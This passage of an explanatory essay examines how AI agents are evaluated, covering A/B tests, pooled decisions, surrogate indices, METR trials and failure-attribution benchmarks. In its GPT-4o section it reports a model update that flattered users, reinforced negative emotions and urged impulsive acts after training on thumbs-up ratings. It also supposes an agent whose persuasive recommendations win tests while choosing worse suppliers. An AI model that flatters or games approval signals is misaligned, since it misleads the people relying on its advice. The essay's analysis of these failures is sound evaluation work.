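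The trial also contradicted many recruiters' expectations. When Jabarian and Henkel asked them to guess the results, 48% expected applicants interviewed by the AI to stay in the job less often, and only 13% expected them to stay more often. Transcripts suggest that the improvement may be partly due to the content of the interviews. The median AI interview covered nine topics, against five for a human recruiter, and the AI interviews contained more of the back-and-forth associated with job offers in human-led interviews. However, about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews. The outcomes in the table do not include this extra time.

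Two features of the trial limit how far its result generalizes. The agent gathered information but people made the hiring decisions, so the trial tested an agent that prepares consequential decisions rather than one that takes them. The interviews were also about as alike as real work gets, since they followed one guide and most were for similar entry-level jobs. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel suggest that automation helps most with this kind of work. When many people carry out the same task, differences in how they do it add noise to the information the firm uses, and a consistent agent reduces that noise. They also found no fall in the productivity of the people hired. The firm supplied the data but had no part in the analysis, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study was complete.

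In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, Jabarian says that PSG now uses randomised trials when it introduces its own AI.

Other firms can buy testing tools. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has added Online Experiments, a feature that compares versions of an agent on real production traffic, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (November 2026). Raindrop, a smaller company, sells a similar tool. VentureBeat reports that Raindrop's customers kept telling it that "Evals pass, agents fail." Agents that do well on evals, the tests a team runs before release, may still go wrong in hours of real work with hundreds of tool calls.

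Some of what vendors sell as experiments are not A/B tests. Pendo's *Compare AI agent versions with experiments*, a help page for another such tool, tells customers to define the control and experiment groups with filters such as model, user segment and date range. It advises them to match segments and dates, which removes some of the differences between the groups. But unless the firm randomly assigned the versions beforehand, the comparison can mislead in the same way as the Office 365 data, in which error messages seemed to keep subscribers loyal.

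### When the average hides the unusual case

Two interviews from the same guide are clearly similar enough to average, but the 250,000 purchasing decisions in the example above may not be, because they cover packaging, software licences, steel and legal advice.

Suppose the developer's test shows that version B raises the success rate from 80% to 84%. Suppose also that one decision in fifty is like the manufacturer's, perhaps because only two bidders can make the part and one is close to bankruptcy. On these decisions, B lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%. The success rate on the other 98% then rises to about 84.5%. The rare decisions lower the overall rate by only half a point, so the developer sees a clear success and releases B.

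The developer has to analyze the unusual cases separately to notice the problem. The average success rate in those cases is 70% across the two versions, so σ² is 0.21, and the sample size rule gives 16 × 0.21 / 0.20² = 84 unusual cases per arm. Only one decision in fifty is unusual, so the test needs 84 / 0.02 = 4,200 decisions per arm. Detecting the four-point overall gain takes only about 1,500 per arm. A developer that stops at 1,500 will have about 30 unusual cases in each arm, and a test of that size would miss the drop in their success rate about 60% of the time.

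In this example the developer has enough decisions for the larger test, since the pool produces 8,400 in twelve days. But the calculation is valid only if somebody knew in advance which cases to look at. If the developer instead divides the decisions into fifty kinds of equal size and checks each one at the usual 5% threshold, two or three kinds will appear to differ by chance even if the versions are identical. Preventing this requires a stricter threshold and therefore more data, about 180 cases of each kind per arm, or 9,000 decisions per arm. The pool would still produce that many in under four weeks.

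Even a large pool can be too small to test rarer kinds of decisions. If only one decision in 5,000 resembles the manufacturer's, the developer needs 420,000 decisions per arm, which would take more than three years at this volume. Somebody also has to judge which decisions resemble each other, and the important risk may come from a feature that nobody recorded, such as the losing bidder's finances.

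The effect of a change can vary a good deal between cases, even within one product. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Jain et al., 2025) describes Cursor's A/B test of a tool that lets its agent search code by meaning rather than by matching text. Both groups used the same model, but only one had the tool. With it, the code that the agent wrote was 0.3% more likely to remain in the user's codebase. In codebases of 1,000 files or more, the gain was 2.6%. The average understated the benefit for owners of large codebases, who would have been right to adopt the tool anyway, but another change could help in some cases and do harm in others.

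The usual reply is that an owner does not have to choose between the pool and its own few cases, because statisticians have ways of combining the two. A simple one gives the owner's own result the weight

w = ω² / (ω² + s²),

and the pool's average the remaining weight. Here ω is how much the true effect varies from one owner to another, as a standard deviation, and s is the standard error of the owner's own estimate. Suppose the pool shows a gain of four points, effects vary between owners with a standard deviation of five points, and the owner has tried both versions on 25 decisions each. The owner's standard error is √(2 × 0.21 / 25), or 13 points, so its own result gets a weight of 13%. If B did 20 points worse than A in the owner's own test, the combined estimate is 0.87 × 4 − 0.13 × 20, which is still a gain of about one point.

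This is good advice for most owners, because a 20-point gap in such a small test is usually luck. The method works well when effects cluster around the average, but it gives the wrong answer for an owner whose case really is different. With an average gain of four points and a standard deviation of five, a true loss of 20 points is almost five standard deviations below the average, so the formula gives it practically no probability. The owner would need a reason from outside the data to believe its own result, such as an explanation of why B mishandles bidders close to bankruptcy.

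Developers can partly address this before release. Datadog advises its customers to keep a separate set of test cases with far more hard cases than normal traffic has, and enough examples of each important subgroup to judge it alone. It also advises them to report each subgroup's results separately. Developers then don't have to wait for rare cases to turn up, but the tests protect only the owners whose kinds of cases are in the set.

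### How many agent actions are irreversible

Unusual cases matter most when a mistake is serious and permanent. The best public figures on how common irreversible actions are come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic used its Claude model to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way.

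Pooling would give far more irreversible calls than any single owner will ever see, about 8,000 in this sample alone if 0.8% of calls are irreversible. But an email to a customer counts the same as the signature on a year's supply contract. The sample also consists of calls rather than tasks, so an agent that edits files all afternoon contributes hundreds of calls and an agent that signs a contract perhaps one. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of all calls, and no other field for more than a few percentage points, so an average over this traffic will mostly reflect coding.

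The figures could also be off in either direction. Anthropic validated Claude's classifications where it could and found that Claude often overestimated human involvement, so the true share of calls with human oversight is probably lower. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests rather than real actions. To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any group of similar actions that comes from too few customers, so the analysis leaves out tasks that only a handful of firms give to their agents. The rule is sensible, but it removes the kind of decision that is hardest to pool. Anthropic also warns that its reassuring averages can hide deployments at the frontier, where agents have more autonomy and the risks are higher.

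### Who runs the test

Even in a perfect pooled test, the developer chooses the metric, sees the results and decides which version to release to the agent's owner. On a social network, the company that runs the A/B test also owns the algorithm. The owner of a pooled agent is in roughly the position of the network's users, who are in group A or group B and may never find out which.

The developer who pools decisions across copies of an agent and the owner of one copy can want different things. Cursor wants edits to survive and users to be satisfied, and most of its customers would agree. But an edit can survive because nobody reviewed it, and a bank may care more about security flaws that surface a year later. For a purchasing agent, the easiest metric for the developer to collect is whether staff accepted its recommendation, while the manufacturer using it wants to know whether the packaging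 arrived on time and intact. A version that writes more persuasive recommendations could win the developer's test and pick worse suppliers.

The developer often lacks the information for a better metric. Anthropic says that it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into a session, so it can see that an agent sent a message but can't reliably tell what the whole task was. It sees more of its own products, and in another report it analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 users of Claude Code, its coding agent. But when another firm builds a purchasing agent on Anthropic's API, only that firm has records of how the contracts turned out. The developer therefore has enough decisions for a test but doesn't know their outcomes, which are known only to individual owners with too few decisions each.

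Owners could close this gap by sending their results to the firm that built the agent. A manufacturer might hesitate to tell an outside company what it paid and which suppliers let it down, especially if its competitors use the same agent and would benefit. A firm that builds purchasing agents for many customers could collect the results under contract, as Cursor can collect signals from its editor. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, which would let an owner's cases count for more. Only customers with a lot of usage could supply enough data for their own version.

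A developer's tests can also interfere with the owner's. In a forum thread that a user called ramoz started, commenters complained about silent A/B tests that they believed Anthropic was running on Claude Code. One argued that this ruined any attempt to study the agent's long-term effectiveness in an organisation, because a bad result might only mean that the organisation was in the worse group. Anonymous comments are poor evidence of what Anthropic did, and the argument goes a little too far. A firm can still compare two sets of instructions fairly by randomly splitting its own tasks between them, if both halves run on whatever version the developer supplies. But if the developer changes that version without notice, the firm cannot tell whether this year's results differ from last year's because of its own decisions. If a new checkpoint came out every five hours, the firm could not even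 identify which agent it had evaluated.

Airlines rely on others to test engines to destruction, and doctors prescribe drugs based on trials that the manufacturers paid for. These customers can accept the average result partly because regulators examine the evidence and ask about atypical patients or conditions. An agent's owner could likewise ask its developer for results on its own kind of case, notice of changes, and the option to stay on an old version for a while. Whether it gets them depends on its bargaining power, which is small for a firm that buys fifty decisions a year.

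### Losing the people to compare with

A developer can use pooled tests to learn whether version B is better than version A. An owner may also want to know whether an agent should make the decision at all. Testing that requires a group of people who work without an agent, and such groups are becoming hard to recruit, at least in programming.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with experienced open-source programmers. Each programmer listed tasks, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The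 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to risk working without AI. A growing number declined to take part, although METR paid $50 an hour for work they had chosen themselves. The drop from $150 an hour in the first trial made the problem worse. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore lost many of the programmers and tasks that AI would have helped most, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. Some participants were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished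 none of them. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any single task had taken.

METR is now considering other designs, each with a drawback. Short, intensive trials with better pay might persuade more people to comply. Randomizing people instead of tasks would prevent participants from holding back the tasks that suit AI best, but enthusiasts would be even less willing to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Researchers could also set the tasks themselves, but they would then be testing work that nobody chose to do. METR also plans to use surveys and records of ordinary AI use, which avoid the recruitment problem but lack a randomized comparison group.

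Comparing two versions of an agent doesn't require anyone to give up AI. But an owner considering whether to take a decision back from the agent needs to compare it with people. PSG could compare its voice agent with human interviewers because it still employed recruiters who did the same job every day. A manufacturer that has left its purchasing to an agent for several years would first have to hire purchasing managers, and then let them choose some of the suppliers.

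## Outcomes that arrive after the test is over

Suppose the developer of the purchasing agent persuades its 5,000 customers to report how their contracts turn out, and gives half of them version B. Within a week the two versions have made enough decisions to detect a five-point gap once the outcomes are known. But a supply contract runs for a year, so the developer has to wait another year to find out which version chose better suppliers.

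Platforms have a milder form of this problem and cope with it by using surrogates. In the model case of Sigerson and colleagues, researchers must use seven days of data to predict how many people will use the platform each day six months later. Doctors have used surrogates for longer. In a cancer trial, researchers may measure whether tumours shrink, because counting deaths would take years.

### Combining early measurements into one prediction

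A single early measurement rarely captures everything that matters later. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to combine several early measurements. The analyst needs two datasets. One, from the experiment, contains the version each unit got, its early measurements S, and any background facts X known beforehand, but not the late outcome Y, which hasn't happened yet. The other, from older records, contains S, X and Y for units outside the experiment.

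From the older records the analyst works out

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average late outcome among units whose early measurements were s and whose background was x. Athey and colleagues call this function the surrogate index. The analyst then computes h for every unit in the experiment and compares the two groups:

effect on Y ≈ (average of h in group B) − (average of h in group A).

Suppose that 85% of the purchasing agent's past contracts with a smooth first month of deliveries turned out well over the year, against 55% of the others. Under version A, 60% of new contracts have a smooth first month, and under version B 70% do. Ignoring background facts for simplicity, the average index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 55 = 73% for A and 76% for B. The developer can therefore estimate, eleven months before the contracts end, that B improves the yearly result by three percentage points.

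When there are several early measurements, the index weights each one by how well it predicted the late outcome in the past, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how much a late delivery matters compared with a wrong invoice.

Testing with the index also takes fewer decisions. In this example the index takes only the values 85% and 55%, so it varies much less from contract to contract than the real outcome, which is either good or bad. By the sample size rule, detecting a three-point gap takes about 3,400 contracts per arm if the developer waits for the outcomes and about 360 if it uses the index. An owner with fifty contracts a year would still need more than fourteen years to fill both arms.

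Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results from four places. They set aside Riverside's long-term results so that it resembled a new experiment, and set aside the information about who had received the training in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego so that those places resembled old records. With only six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the method came close to the true long-run effects. Its estimate for average employment also had a standard error 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the full nine years of data.

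### What has to be true for the prediction to work

The method rests on three assumptions, and the purchasing agent could break any of them.

Units must be assigned to versions at random, or at least any difference between the groups must come from facts the analyst has recorded. If purchasing managers choose the version and give B their easy contracts, B will have smoother first months even if it is no better than A.

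The whole effect of the version must also pass through the early measurements. Once the analyst knows how the first month went, knowing which version signed the contract must not help predict the rest of the year. Suppose version B gets smooth starts partly by accepting a clause that lets the supplier raise its prices after six months. If, in every hundred contracts, the clause spoils five that would otherwise have gone well, B's true effect is a loss of two points, but the index still shows a gain of three. Athey and colleagues mention a similar worry about schools, where smaller classes may raise pupils' later earnings through skills that test scores don't capture.

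Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, point out that nobody can detect such a bypass from the two sets of data alone, because neither set contains both the version and the late outcome. They also describe a subtler problem, in which a hidden factor affects both the early measurement and the late outcome. For example, suppliers with sound finances tend to start smoothly and finish well. Version B might get smoother starts by asking suppliers to build up stock in advance, which does nothing for their finances. If finances account for two-thirds of the 30-point gap between smooth and rough starters, B's true improvement is one point, although the index gives three. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, warn that such hidden factors lead platforms to overestimate long-term effects.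 In the worst case, a change raises short-term engagement but reduces the number of users who stay.

Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which regulators approved drugs for irregular heartbeats because the drugs made them less frequent. Researchers later found that the drugs raised the risk of death from heart disease, but by then they had caused thousands of deaths. The leukaemia drug Gleevec, by contrast, was first approved based on blood counts, and later studies confirmed that patients lived longer.

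The third assumption is that the link between early and late results is the same in the old records as in the new experiment. Hsiao and Parast think this is often unrealistic in medicine, because a new study may give the treatment differently or enrol different patients. Some direct evidence now also comes from the delivery company DoorDash, where Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined 196 past experiments in *Many Hands Make Light Work*. If the second and third assumptions held and the links were roughly linear, the differences between versions would develop over time in the same way as the outcomes themselves. They did not (p = 0.00002). The experiments also differed among themselves. For each of about 1,000 metrics, the paper compared the 50 most similar past results with all the others, and in about 77% of cases the similar results followed a significantly different pattern.

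A failed assumption doesn't show up in the index. Sigerson and colleagues report that estimates from a surrogate index often have much narrower margins of error than long-run measurements, especially when the early measurements explain little of the variation in the late outcome. This happens in the example, where the index needs only 360 contracts because a smooth first month explains only about a tenth of the variation in how contracts turn out, and the calculation leaves out any doubt about the assumptions. Workshop participants added that a precise estimate can greatly erode trust if it later proves wrong.

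### How often early results mislead platforms

Surrogates have worked better for platforms than this list of failures suggests. Most of the workshop's participants did not consider reversals a prevalent concern, whether a change helps at first and harms later or the other way round. They thought the public literature exaggerates reversals because they make better stories. Researchers at Microsoft looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later significant in the other, and found none.

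In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) re-analysed 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test arms. They used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days, then compared the decision Netflix would have made from the prediction with the one it would have made from the full data. The two agreed about 95% of the time.

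Much of this agreement arises because most new versions aren't worth launching on either measure. The two-week index identified 65% of the arms that deserved a launch on the two-month data, and 79% of the arms it identified deserved one. Together with the 95% agreement, these figures imply that about one arm in ten deserved a launch, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month decisions about 90% of the time.

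The index still avoided the most serious error, as it never recommended a change that the two-month data showed to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues also argue that missed winners matter less when tests are short, because Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for them, and shorter tests could increase its testing capacity by as much as 300%. But two months is not very long, and the first 14 days make up more than a fifth of the 63-day average that they help to predict.

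Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, compared estimates from a surrogate index with the effect on revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, they could not tell the two apart. They also used the index to choose whom to target. Sigerson and colleagues note that the test comparing this policy with one based on the true outcomes had too little data to reveal a modest difference.

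An effect can keep the same direction but change enough in size to alter a decision. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but only 2.5% later. Pandora, a music service, found that the effect of playing more advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Several of the known reversals concern the quality of what users see. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules. The rules against clickbait and against pages that exist to show advertisements made the biggest difference. After a month the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else.

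Two other platforms' changes looked harmful at first and turned out well:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and was higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent users only the notifications relevant to them | Time spent on the site fell | Time spent was higher than in the comparison group after a year |

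In each case, the early result would have led a team to make the wrong decision. Bing's test of deliberately worse search results suggests why. Users at first reworded their queries to finish the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. An owner who counted queries in the first week would have seen an increase.

The workshop's participants named two other areas where reversals are more common. Games that push players to spend more can earn extra revenue at first but then lose the players, and some pricing tests mislead because of when customers book. Nobody knows how many other cases exist. Participants acknowledged that there is little public, systematic evidence on how effects develop over time, and that platforms mostly reserve long experiments for their most important changes. Teams also stop tests early when the first results are very bad, so they rarely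 learn whether the change would have recovered.

### Where platforms can't find a good surrogate

The simplest surrogate is the long-run metric itself, measured early, as in the Netflix study. Participants in the workshop said that more elaborate combinations often fail to beat it, but that it works poorly when the outcome is an infrequent, one-time event, such as booking a trip. Most users book nothing during a two-week test, so the platform has to look for other signs that they intend to. The participants said it also works poorly for a new product or a radical change to an existing one, because past experience then offers little guidance.

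Participants generally agreed that an index works well only among experiments of the same kind. A platform that learned its index from tests of notifications could be badly misled if it used it to judge a change in ranking. Even within one kind of experiment, a team can make the index unreliable by optimizing for it. Suppose past tests show that changes which increase activity on day 7 also increase it on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day 7 but perhaps not on day 60.

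For these reasons the participants preferred to learn the link between early and late results from past experiments instead of ordinary records. An experiment shows what happens to the late result when somebody deliberately changes the early one, so a hidden cause like the suppliers' finances distorts the estimated link less. But few platforms have run enough long experiments to do this. They need at least as many as there are early measurements in the index, and in practice more, because the effects are small and noisy.

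Hartog and colleagues propose a method that uses past experiments to predict the later results of a new one. For each past experiment, they record only the difference between the versions on each day, and use the early differences to predict the difference on day 55. For a new experiment, they base the prediction on the past experiments whose early differences were most similar. The method doesn't assume that the early measurements capture the whole effect on each user, or that every past experiment is comparable. At DoorDash, it predicted day 55 more accurately than simpler methods that used the same summary data. The researchers started with 50 completed experiments and worked up to 140.

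### Agents whose versions disappear first

A purchasing agent belongs on the participants' list of hard cases. A supply contract is an infrequent, one-time event, with no obvious short version that a developer could measure after two weeks. Moving purchasing from people to an agent is also a radical change.

The manufacturer could still try to learn an index from contracts its managers signed in earlier years. Suppose it has 100 of them, 65 with a smooth first month, and finds the 30-point gap used above. With so few contracts, the margin of error on that gap is about 19 points either way. The three-point gain for version B could then be anywhere from one to five points, even if all the assumptions hold and the developer knows exactly how much B improves the first month. The assumptions are also doubtful, because people chose the suppliers in those records, perhaps after visiting their factories,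 while the agent may favour suppliers who write good bids. A smooth first month might mean less for the agent's suppliers than it did for the managers'.

Contracts suit the method better than feeds do in one respect. A new feed ranking keeps affecting users for as long as the platform uses it, which breaks the classical assumption that early measurements capture the whole effect. A purchasing agent acts once, when it signs, unless it also manages the contract afterwards. The developer can therefore withdraw a version and still learn from its contracts a year later. A developer that tested 25 changes a year on pooled decisions, and collected the outcomes, would have 50 finished experiments after three years, as many as Hartog and colleagues started with. The manufacturer, with its fifty decisions a year, could never complete that many alone. Simulated suppliers could give answers immediately,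 but someone would still have to check them against real contracts.

An AI model may be updated several times before a contract it chose can be judged. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by 2 May 2025, about one every ten weeks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). If a manufacturer had used the original version to choose a supplier in the month of its launch, the model would have been updated five times before the one-year contract came up for review. OpenAI began withdrawing one of those updates three days after finishing its rollout on 25 April 2025.

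If versions last ten weeks and contracts a year, each version is replaced before its first results arrive. Those results help the owner only if newer versions behave like the old one. When a firm reviews a purchasing manager's contracts from last year, the manager still works there and can explain the choices and learn from them, but the owner of an agent may no longer be able to run the version it is reviewing. The owner could ask the developer for a fixed version and keep it for several years, but it would miss every improvement made in that time. Cursor avoids the problem because its users react quickly, though it expects feedback to become less frequent as tasks get longer.

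### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew shows that an early measurement can mislead even a company with more than enough users for any test. In April 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI both trained the model and ran the product.

OpenAI makes such an update much as Cursor does, by training an existing model further with reinforcement learning on reward signals such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

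OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the new model. It ran automated tests of the model's behaviour and of abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as safety tests that focused on harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

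The automated tests generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them). Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related matters such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. It launched the new version despite the testers' unease because users had responded well.

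The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

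In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its fuller account adds that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If so, the same kind of signal, thumbs-up ratings, helped first to train the model and then to decide the A/B test. A model that has learned to please users will probably do well in a test of whether users are pleased, regardless of the quality of its advice.

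OpenAI wanted to know whether the update was good for its users, and used whether they liked the answers as a surrogate. The two usually go together, since a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong. The surrogate failed here because the update made answers more agreeable without making them better, much as a weekly notification raises activity on day 7.

Running the test longer with the same ratings might not have helped. OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of full use, so it lacked a measurement of sycophancy more than it lacked time. Slower harms are harder to judge. Somebody who quit a job or broke off a friendship on the model's advice may have learned only months later whether it was a mistake, and OpenAI's two accounts include no measurements of such effects. They also give no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the new version.

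OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a launch, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, and planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It hadn't done this in April because it expected the update to be minor.

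These changes give human judgement more influence over launches. At Bing and Amazon, experiments corrected managers who had guessed wrong, but here the testers' impressions were a better guide than the experiment. One case can't show how often that happens, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers were wrong. If testers feel uneasy about many harmless updates, stopping a launch whenever they do would hold back good ones.

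Since then, statisticians have worked on ways to estimate the danger before the late results are in. Hsiao and Parast, who apply their method to schizophrenia trials, calculate the probability that a treatment that improves the surrogate will still harm patients. They start with several finished studies that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome, and estimate how the link between the two varies from study to study. For a new study that has only the surrogate, they simulate several hundred possible sets of final outcomes, letting the link vary about as much as it did in the earlier studies. They estimate the risk as the share of simulations in which the treatment does harm.

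Hung and Chen handle hidden common causes by adding measurements that reflect them indirectly, such as an ability test taken before a job-training course. On data from Job Corps, an American training programme, their estimates came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. But the method still assumes that the treatment affects the final outcome only through what the early measurements capture.

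A developer could apply Hsiao and Parast's calculation to updates like the one in April 2025, using users' ratings as the early marker. The developer would first need ratings from several earlier updates, along with records of how users fared months after each one. For a purchasing agent, the developer would need several past tests whose contracts had run their full year.

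## Tracing an outcome back to one decision

Suppose the year is over, the manufacturer's supply contract has gone badly, and the manufacturer wants to know why. An A/B test shows which of two versions does better on average without identifying the decisions that made the difference, so it doesn't explain why this contract went badly.

Platforms rarely need to know more than that. If users return less often under a new ranking, the team goes back to the old one, and nobody has to find the post that drove a particular user away. The team can also test parts of the change separately to find which one did the harm. But the owner of an agent that has just lost a lot of money needs to know what caused the loss before deciding whether to rewrite its instructions, switch models, take away its right to sign contracts, or change nothing because the loss was bad luck.

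### A project that fails after 100 steps

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the problem of dividing responsibility for a result among earlier steps credit assignment. Suppose a firm has four AI agents launch a new kettle, in a run of 100 steps with three handovers:

- At step 12, the research agent estimates demand at 10,000 kettles and notes that its survey data are two years old. The true figure is 7,000.
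- At step 25, it hands over to the planning agent with a summary that leaves out the note.
- At step 50, after a second handover, the purchasing agent orders 10,000 kettles at €20 each.
- At step 72, after a third handover, the operations agent checks the order and approves it without looking at recent sales.
- At step 75, it pays the supplier, which ends the firm's right to cancel.
- At step 90, a competitor cuts its prices, and demand falls by 3,000.

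The firm sells 4,000 kettles at €35 each, can't sell the rest, and loses €60,000. The table shows what would have happened with a smaller order or without the price cut.

| | Competitor keeps its prices | Competitor cuts its prices |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 7,000 | €105,000 profit | Breaks even |
| Order of 10,000 | €45,000 profit | €60,000 loss |

The oversized order cost the firm €60,000 in either market, and the price cut cost it €105,000 with either order. Neither alone would have caused a loss. The owner observes only the bottom right cell and has to estimate the other three from assumptions about what customers would have bought.

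The agents could also have avoided the oversized order at any of the first five steps in the list. But nobody can be sure that the planning agent would have acted on the missing note, since an agent may respond differently to the same situation on another run.

Researchers who study failed runs use different rules for deciding which step to blame. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) blames the earliest step whose error led to the failure, which here is the estimate at step 12. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames a later step if an agent there had the job of catching the error and missed it, which here is the check at step 72. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) blames the action that puts the goal out of reach,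 which here is the payment at step 75. The owner would respond with fresher data under the first rule, a stricter check under the second, and a human signature on large payments under the third.

None of these rules would trace the outcome to the price cut, since it was not an agent's step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises engineers to rule out faults in the environment and the evaluation before blaming an agent.

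The firm could use random assignment to study a single step, for example by requiring survey data less than six months old in half of its launches. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 70% to 75% would again take about 1,344 launches per group. Even then, the firm would learn only how much fresh data helps the average launch, and it still wouldn't know why this one failed.

### Asking a model to find the faulty step

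An engineer can look for the mistake by reading the trajectory, the full record of a run. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) puts the time this takes at several minutes to tens of minutes per failed run. Researchers have tried using language models to do this work, which they call automated failure attribution.

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well a model can trace a failure to one decision. It consists of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The model reads a run and has to name both. Of these runs, 126 are short, averaging nine steps, and 58 are longer, averaging 29. According to Naagarajan and Streif, the benchmark's original methods found the right step in 25.5% of the short runs and 8.8% of the long ones.

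Newer models do better. Zheng and colleagues tested several in October 2026, and the best found the step in 52% of the short runs and 39% of the long ones. The scores are all multiples of 1/63 for the short runs and 1/28 for the long ones, so the test sets probably had only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. With 28 runs, the margin of error on the 39% is about 18 points.

Chen and colleagues built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. Unlike Who&When, it records what each agent read as well as what it wrote. The same method found the right step in 17% of runs with only the outputs and in 30% with the full record. Letting it rerun the system from a suspect step raised its score to 33%. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. An owner who wants to trace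 failures should therefore store the agents' inputs too.

Jiang and colleagues got the highest score by training a model to find the step that caused a failure. They used TracerTraj, a dataset from *AgenTracer*. The dataset's makers labelled failed runs by replaying them with changes and by planting faults. The trained model found the right step in 63% of test runs, compared with 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model without this training.

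| Failed runs | Tested by | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | Zheng and colleagues | 67% (Claude Opus 5) | 52% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Who&When, long | Zheng and colleagues | 82% (Claude Opus 5) | 39% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues | 67% | 33% |
| TracerTraj | Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 63% |

Models identify the agent that made a mistake much more often than the step where it happened. Knowing the agent is enough for some repairs. An owner who knows that the research agent made the mistake can at least look at its sources.

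### What the scores measure

It is hard to say which step decided the outcome. When Chen and colleagues had experts label the runs independently, their agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Naagarajan and Streif found that 81% of the 143 runs in another benchmark, TRAIL, contained more than one marked error, with about four on average.

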